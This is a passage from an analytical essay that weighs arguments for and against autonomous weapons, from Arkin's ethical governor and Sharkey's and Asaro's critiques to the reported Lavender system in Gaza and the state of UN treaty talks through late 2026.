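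Sharkey's criticism is largely correct. Arkin and colleagues describe accurate target identification as an assumption of their research and say it is beyond the state of the art in most situations. If the recognition software mistakes a farmer with a hoe for a rifleman, the governor will check whether he is near a hospital or a mosque and, if he is not, allow the shot. But Sharkey goes too far when he says that the system has no inference engine. The prototype contained a program that used its rules to draw conclusions, though only from the few facts it was given.

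Sharkey also doubts that autonomous weapons can distinguish combatants from civilians. He says cameras, infrared sensors and lasers may reveal that something is human, but not much more, and that British teenagers defeat surveillance cameras by putting their hoods up. He cites the Israeli Harpy, a weapon already in service, which searches for radar signals and dives onto any source that its database does not list as friendly. It cannot distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft site from one on the roof of a school.

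He also argues that a computer needs a precise specification, which the law does not provide. The 1949 Geneva Convention leaves the matter to common sense, and the 1977 Protocol defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Finally, he argues that even a machine with perfect vision would lack the common sense and battlefield awareness that people use to interpret what they see.

The most useful part of Sharkey's critique is his distinction between an "easy" and a "hard" problem of proportionality. The easy problem is to limit the damage from an attack that someone has already decided to make, by choosing the right munition and aiming it well. The US military already had software for this, called bugsplat. If 200 children are in a school near the target, such software might pick a bomb that kills fifty of them instead of all. The hard problem is whether to attack at all when fifty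 children will die. Sharkey says this decision requires a qualitative judgment by an accountable human commander.

Arkin's prototype supports Sharkey's criticism. Its estimator solves the easy problem, which is finding the least harmful way to strike. The hard problem is deciding how much harm a target justifies, and people do that for the machine. One person has already specified in a lookup table that a target of importance 5 justifies high collateral damage, and somebody else has to say which targets are a 5. A defender of Arkin could answer that humans should make the judgment and the machine should only carry it out. But like any judgment made before launch, a target's importance rating can go out of date while the drone searches.

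Sharkey also objects to Arkin's wording. He borrows the term "wishful mnemonics" from Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, who criticized researchers for naming parts of their programs after abilities the programs did not have. Arkin's "guilt" is a number that switches off weapons when it reaches a set value, much as a thermostat switches off the heating. Sharkey suggests "weapons disabler" as a more neutral name. He also disputes Arkin's claim that a robot shows compassion by obeying the laws of war, arguing that by this standard his refrigerator is compassionate for letting his children take food.

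Arkin's group added a footnote saying that the robot does not feel guilt. But the Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment (ARO)* also describes the project's aim as "an artificial conscience", and an official reading that phrase may well expect more than a number and a threshold. The criticism doesn't show that the mechanism is useless, since a device that disarms a robot after unexpected civilian deaths might be worth having whatever it is called.

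Sharkey would rather spend the money on training soldiers better and holding them to account. Arkin's own survey gives this some support, since a third of the Marines and over a quarter of the soldiers did not agree that their superiors had made it clear they must not mistreat noncombatants. An army could start to fix that failure of leadership without robots. But the troops who did not know how to respond to an ethical situation said they had received ethical training.

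### Whether doubts about future machines are justified

Arkin, like Anderson and Waxman, distrusts sweeping claims about what machines will never do. He sees no fundamental scientific barrier to building such a system. In the essay on non-combatants, he writes that saying nobody can build one "does not make it true". If it did, he argues, the world would have no supersonic aircraft, submarines or self-driving cars.

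Those examples are all successes, and it would be just as easy to list predictions of success that failed. Anybody can check whether an aircraft has passed the speed of sound, but checking whether a robot chose its targets lawfully requires knowing who the dead were and what the attacker could reasonably have expected.

Sharkey's position is less absolute than his opponents suggest. He expects limited recognition in tightly constrained settings within fifty years, and he suspects that human-level discrimination may be beyond any practical amount of computing. In a footnote he admits that, as a scientist, he cannot exclude "some black swan event" that would change his mind, but he thinks it wrong to rely on one when innocent lives are at stake. He and Arkin agree about the machines of 2012, and neither claims certainty about later ones. They disagree about what to do in the meantime. Sharkey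 wants a ban that covers development, which would stop much of the research that might prove him wrong. Arkin's moratorium would allow that research but forbid use until it succeeds, which seems to fit better with the uncertainty both men admit.

### Atrocities without anger

Arkin and Sharkey mostly discuss whether machines could follow the rules. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) question the assumption that removing emotion makes killing more restrained. They accept that rage and fear cause atrocities but call this explanation "excessively narrow", because some of the worst killing in history was cold and methodical.

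Renic and Schwarz give several examples. During the Second Boer War, British forces swept the country in systematic drives and measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, the Pentagon under Robert McNamara judged progress by body counts, which encouraged troops to count almost any Vietnamese person in loose black clothing as a potential enemy. In the American drone program, an intelligence source said that analysts came to refer to a target as a "selector" and not by name. Renic and Schwarz also discuss the Nazi camps, but say explicitly that they do not regard autonomous weapons as morally equivalent to genocide. In their account, officials in all these cases sorted people into fixed categories, and authority and routine then relieved everyone else of the need to think about it.

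Arkin partly anticipates this, listing pressure for a high body count among the causes of war crimes and warning of "numbed killing" by drone operators thousands of miles away. He replies that genocidal thinking and similar motives are alien to artificial intelligence. That is true, but the people who write a weapon's constraints could still have such motives. A government that defined every man in a district as a combatant could load that definition into the machines, and no soldier would be there to refuse or to miss on purpose. Arkin cites a study from the Second World War in which only 15% of 400 men had fired at enemy positions during an engagement. He treats this reluctance as a military weakness, but it might also have saved some people who should not have died.

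Renic and Schwarz show that Anderson's comparison is incomplete. He counts what frightened or vengeful soldiers do against orders but leaves out the unlawful orders that machines would carry out. Renic and Schwarz do not show that autonomous weapons must make war crueler. In each of their cases, the cruelty began with human policy, and a machine with strict, honestly written prohibitions might not have carried out some of the attacks that obedient soldiers did.

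### The evidence in 2026

Sharkey's forecasts about recognition were too pessimistic. Software now routinely picks out people and vehicles in video, well within his fifty years, and general-purpose AI models can reason about everyday scenes as no program could in 2012. His point about definitions is also weaker now, because engineers no longer have to write down what a soldier looks like and can instead train software on thousands of labeled images.

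The difficulty now lies in labeling the training images. Renic and Schwarz write that people first decide which images show an "enemy", and the software then calculates how closely a new image resembles them. That can work well for tanks, but less well for fighters without uniforms, because a single image may not show their conduct. Renic and Schwarz add that such systems can fail when conditions differ even slightly from their training data, and conditions in war change constantly. Learned recognition also undoes part of Arkin's plan, because people can read the governor's rules but not the neural network that would supply its facts.

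Experience with drones in Ukraine doesn't settle whether software can choose targets lawfully. Many drones there can fly the last stretch to a target by themselves after a pilot has picked it, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. A high hit rate for such a drone shows that it can follow the target the pilot chose, but it is little evidence of whether software would have chosen lawfully. Even for a drone that finds its own targets, the hit rate would include hits on the wrong truck.

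Arkin has meanwhile turned to measurement, with funding from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes "Autonomous Readiness Levels". A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean a percentage improvement on that minimum. Letters can record extra merits, such as deliberate efforts to reduce civilian harm. The score would combine the difficulty of the mission, the design of the weapon and its behavior in many simulated variants of the mission.

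Two of the four researchers work for Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, so their view of what testing still lacks carries some weight. They write that new methods "must be used to characterize their performance in the battlespace". Their own method is still under development, and they report no test results. Their worked example is the convoy between the hospital, the flats and the taxi that Arkin's team simulated in 2009. The scale also measures a weapon against a lawyer's minimum, so a weapon could score well above 1 even if soldiers would have done better.

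No published study appears to have compared how many mistakes soldiers and autonomous weapons make when given the same targeting decisions with civilians present. The materials for such a study are improving. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) published a set of scenarios for the UN's disarmament research institute in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, and researchers could test both people and software on such scenarios.

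Even a careful experiment would have trouble testing the central claim. Anderson expects machines to do better mainly because soldiers are afraid, angry or exhausted. Volunteers at a screen aren't, so a laboratory would probably understate the machines' advantage. It would also make the software's task easier by leaving out the smoke, jamming and deliberate deception of war. Combat records include all of these conditions, but armies often don't know, or don't say, who the people they killed were. The most practical first test may be a narrower one, in which remote pilots and software judge the same recorded drone footage under the same time limit, using cases where investigators later established who was a civilian.

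## Peter Asaro's objection to machines deciding, and the dispute over a ban

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Peter Asaro (2012) replied to the draft that Anderson and Waxman had released that April. He argued that machines should not decide to kill people, however well they do it, so no test of accuracy would settle his objection. Asaro, a philosopher, was also a campaigner. In 2009 he, Noel Sharkey and two others had formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which called for talks on prohibiting autonomous weapons.

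### Why good performance would not be enough

Asaro separates whether a machine could make lethal decisions to an acceptable standard from whether it should make them at all. Comparing the mistakes of soldiers and robots, as Anderson proposes, can answer only the first question.

His main example is a civilian who joins the fighting. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations, or to kill or injure people, or destroy things, that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly, or be an integral part of an operation that does. It must also be intended to support one side against the other, a requirement the guidance calls "belligerent nexus".

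Suppose the man beside the rocket launcher has a rifle and starts shooting. Soldiers may shoot back if he is firing at them, but if he is firing at looters who have come for the bakery, he is not helping either side and remains a civilian. A camera might record much the same scene in both cases, so an observer needs some understanding of his intentions and of what is going on in the village to tell them apart. Asaro points out that the Red Cross wrote guidelines rather than rules because somebody has to interpret them.

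Asaro infers that the law gives attackers a duty to consider the lives they may take, rather than a calculation to perform. In his view, only people can fulfill that duty. He argues that an officer can pass the authority to kill to another responsible human but not to a machine, and that without human judgment nobody can guarantee that a killing is not arbitrary. He compares this to due process in court, where people have a right to question whether a rule fits their case. He concludes that a human should review every machine decision to use lethal force, even if the machine's decisions are "measurably better than human performance".

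The example shows that the task is hard, which supports Noel Sharkey, but it gives no reason to reject a machine that had learned to do the task better than soldiers. Asaro's objection to such a machine depends on the claim that the law requires a human to decide. The treaties do address human beings, but diplomats wrote most of these treaties when only humans were choosing targets. Anderson and Waxman hold that letting a machine select targets does not in itself violate the law of armed conflict, and no rule in the Geneva Conventions or their first Protocol expressly forbids it.

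The charge of arbitrariness has a similar problem. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) also calls killing by such machines arbitrary, but it accepts that in armed conflict the rules of distinction and proportionality can determine which killings are arbitrary. On that view, a machine that reliably obeyed both rules would not kill arbitrarily, so the dispute is again about how well machines can follow them. Human Rights Watch thinks machines are unlikely ever to do so reliably, and it has a separate objection based on dignity.

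Enemy soldiers also get nothing like a hearing before they are killed. The law permits gunners to shell a trench and kill people they have never seen. Asaro could reply that somebody at least decided to shell that trench. But a commander who sends a drone to destroy any launcher in a certain valley during the next hour has also made a decision. Asaro wants a human decision "regarding those lives in each and every use of force", and he would have to explain why the order to shell the trench meets that standard but the order to search the valley doesn't.

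### The "package" and the driverless car

Anderson and Waxman find Asaro's kind of objection difficult to address because it "stops with a moral principle that one either accepts or does not accept". They answer with their own principle that how consistently an attacker obeys the laws of war is morally more important than whether the "package" is machine or human.

They expect public attitudes to shift toward their view. They predict that people will hand more life-and-death tasks to driverless cars and surgical robots because the machines prove safer. A society used to that will then expect the same technology on the battlefield, they argue, and may think it wrong to withhold it.

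The comparison with driverless cars works well for bystanders but badly for the person the weapon is meant to kill. Someone in the queue outside the bakery, like a pedestrian crossing the road, wants not to be hit and might reasonably prefer whichever driver or attacker makes fewer mistakes. But driverless cars are not built to choose which people should die, so accepting them does not commit anyone to accepting weapons that are.

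Anderson and Waxman also warn that a general principle against machines making lethal decisions would cause difficulties far beyond weapons. Asaro seems content with this wider reach and suggests that similar arguments might apply to automated arrest, deportation, eviction and denial of health care.

Robert Sparrow, another founder of the robot arms control committee, tried to explain in *Robots and Respect* (2016) what might be wrong with a robot that kills only lawful targets. He concedes that the ethical case for autonomous weapons in some restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit. But he argues, following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, that even enemies owe each other a minimal acknowledgment of their humanity. A soldier who shoots at another soldier has some relationship to him as a person, and Sparrow thinks this relationship is missing when a robot selects the target.

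Bombs and cruise missiles are a problem for the argument, since the people who launch them may know almost nothing about the people they kill. Sparrow also accepts that convention partly determines what counts as disrespect. If so, the objection could weaken as people got used to autonomous weapons, much as Anderson and Waxman predict.

Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, opposes autonomous weapons but doubts that campaigners should rely on dignity alone. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), she points out that "dignity" has several meanings and that other weapons violate it too. She recommends combining the dignity argument with objections about legal compliance and international stability, which seems wise. Dignity is a good reason to keep humans in charge when machines and soldiers make about the same number of mistakes,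 or when nobody knows which make more. It is much less persuasive if keeping humans in charge would kill many more civilians, who also have dignity.

### A machine that only advises

Asaro also makes a separate, practical argument. If a machine could tell civilians from combatants better than people can, an army could use it to advise soldiers. The benefit that Anderson fears losing would then survive a ban on letting machines decide.

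An army could go further and let the machine block attacks but never start them. Arkin's governor could in principle check a human's shot as well as a robot's. Asaro's principle concerns the decision to start using lethal force, so it would seem to allow this. Soldiers might hate a rifle that sometimes won't fire, and one of them could be killed if it wrongly blocked a shot. But the device would intervene in the cases Anderson worries about, when a frightened or angry person is about to shoot someone they shouldn't.

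Anderson and Waxman give two reasons why a human may not be available to take the advice. An enemy can jam or hack the link between operator and weapon, and one remedy is to cut the link and let the weapon follow its own programming. Combat, especially between aircraft, may also become too fast for people.

Both problems are real, but they mostly explain why armies want autonomy, not why it would make civilians safer. When a drone loses its link before anyone has picked a target, it can return or crash harmlessly. Losing that attack may matter a great deal militarily. If the pilot has already picked the target, as with many drones in Ukraine, the drone can finish the attack without choosing a target itself. Speed matters most in missile defense, for which Asaro is willing to discuss exemptions. The hardest case for him is a robot that guards peacekeepers from snipers, because people could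 die while it waits for approval.

Both sides also see a danger in ineffective human supervision. Anderson and Waxman warn that an operator supervising a weapon may have too little time or information to make a difference. Asaro describes a poorly trained person who presses a button to approve a list of targets and "may be no better than an automaton". He calls it irresponsible to design a system that way.

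### Target recommendation in Gaza

The best-known test of that warning comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine into a system called Lavender, based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said it scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Humans still approved the attacks, so Lavender was a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon.

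One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The army had reportedly checked several hundred of the names by hand and found about 90% correct. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The officers said the number of names also depended on the score the army required, the problem of confidence thresholds that Anderson and Waxman described in 2013.

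The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or to predict whether a person was one. It described its systems as tools for analysts, who had to verify independently that each target met the legal definition. The denial and the claims it disputes both come from people involved in the war, and neither rests on records that outsiders can inspect.

If the officers are right, the army could have spent more than 20 seconds on each name. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Spending half an hour on each name would take 18,500 hours, or under five working weeks for a hundred analysts. That would not catch every error, and a strike on a moving target can't always wait, but the software did not prevent a serious check of the list.

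Gaza is also a poor test of whether machines make fewer mistakes than people, because nobody has published an error rate for analysts who worked without Lavender. The 10% figure measures only mistakes about whether people belonged to the armed groups, not how many bystanders died with them. The officers said that their superiors, not the software, had decided how many civilian deaths to accept. One officer told the Guardian that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had just lost a friend, which is close to Anderson's argument, but he also said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this "made it easier."

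An American experiment suggests the problem extends beyond one army. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked volunteers to tell enemies from civilians in briefly shown images and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed with the volunteers, they usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

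These people were not trained analysts, and the same habit would have made them more accurate if the adviser had been good. But then the human would add little beyond formal approval. Asaro's alternative needs people who follow the machine when it is right and catch its errors. To do this, they need time and some information of their own, and a treaty that only required human approval would guarantee neither.

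### Whether a ban could work

Anderson and Waxman call growing automation in weapons "frankly inevitable", because the technology is also spreading through civilian life and war is getting faster. Asaro answers that inventions look inevitable only afterward. Electric cars had existed for a century when he wrote, yet few people thought a switch to them was certain. Even if engineers can build a weapon, governments choose whether to accept its use. Anderson and Waxman partly concede this, noting that the prohibition on poison gas has held up well. States also banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely.

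They also argue that autonomy will arrive in small steps, with no clear point at which a weapon stops being under human control. Asaro calls this an inverted slippery slope, in which people accept the end result because no single step seemed too awful. He proposes to prevent this with a rule that a human must be meaningfully involved in each decision to use lethal force. He is right that the law can set a limit on something that changes gradually, as it does with the speed of cars.

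Enforcing the limit is harder because, as Anderson and Waxman note, whether a system is autonomous may depend less on its design than on what its operators do. An inspector can count landmines in a warehouse but can't tell by looking at a drone whether it needs a person's approval to fire, and a software update could remove that requirement. Asaro expects a ban to be about as difficult to implement as other arms treaties, which seems too optimistic.

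Anderson and Waxman went too far in predicting that agreement on what counts as a prohibited autonomous weapon would be "unattainable". In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Agreeing on a definition is easier than agreeing to give up the weapons, however, and their strongest prediction was that the states most likely to build these weapons would not accept limits.

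### The landmine treaty as a precedent

The 1997 Ottawa Convention prohibits antipersonnel mines. Anderson and Waxman grant that many people consider it quite successful but call it "very much the exception rather than the rule". Asaro says the treaty made mines less profitable to manufacture and harder to use without repercussions, though it did not eliminate them. More than 160 states joined, and they destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, according to the ban campaign's own Landmine Monitor. The United States, Russia, China and India did not join.

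Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have since left the treaty. They gave notice in 2025, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although its terms do not allow a state to withdraw while at war.

Anderson and Waxman can fairly cite these withdrawals as the defection they predicted. The states that left feared an enemy that had never joined, and a state in that position would probably be just as unwilling to give up autonomous drones, which may prove far more useful than mines. But the treaty restrained all five for years, and most members remain in it. Asaro never promised that a ban would stop every use of autonomous weapons. It would have to reduce harm, and a treaty can do that even if a few states leave when war seems close.

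### The treaty talks up to late 2026

Since 2014 most of the diplomacy has taken place in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 its members told a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that this text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later over 70 states supported negotiating from it, as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports.

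The UN General Assembly has pressed for progress but cannot require it. On 1 December 2025 it adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. At the committee stage that November, the resolution called on the Geneva group to complete its work with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The 2026 resolution received 163 votes, according to the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

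The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that most states supported a binding protocol by 2028. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and his account of the closed sessions relies partly on what delegates told him. Early on Saturday, 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions had been removed.

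States therefore have until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument that may or may not be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", but it missed the secretary-general's 2026 deadline for negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any member can block the next step too.

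The Geneva decision prohibits nothing. The rolling text of 2025 would mainly have prohibited weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that nobody could use lawfully, which existing law already prohibits. It would also have required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over other autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch wants a much broader treaty that would prohibit weapons that operate without meaningful human control and weapons that target people. Operators could maintain control partly by limiting where a weapon searches, for how long and for what. That is a looser requirement than the one Asaro proposed in 2012, which was that a human decide on each use of force.

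A treaty of that kind would rule out less of what Anderson defends than the ban he attacked in 2013. Warships could probably keep Phalanx, and an army might still send a drone to hunt launchers in an empty desert, if its operators set tight enough limits. The robot that shoots snipers would be illegal, as would any machine that replaced soldiers at a checkpoint. Fear and anger do the most damage in those jobs, so the treaty would prevent the largest benefits Anderson thinks possible, though the evidence for his argument is also weakest there.

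None of the main military powers supports a treaty on these lines. Russia and the United States want fewer restrictions. China has said it would ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its 2022 proposal counts a weapon as unacceptable only if, among other things, nobody can switch it off and it evolves by itself. Few armies would want such a weapon. India has called a binding treaty premature. Supporters could leave the Geneva forum and write a treaty by majority vote, as Human Rights Watch recommends, but it would probably start without the main military powers, as the landmine treaty did.

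Anderson and Waxman's alternative to a treaty is also in trouble. They wanted the United States to build common standards gradually through international dialogue. In 2025 the General Assembly considered a separate resolution on military AI, which authorized a three-day meeting in 2026 for states to exchange views. The United States had voted for a similar resolution the year before, but this time it voted no, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation objected that the resolution risked starting a move toward global governance.
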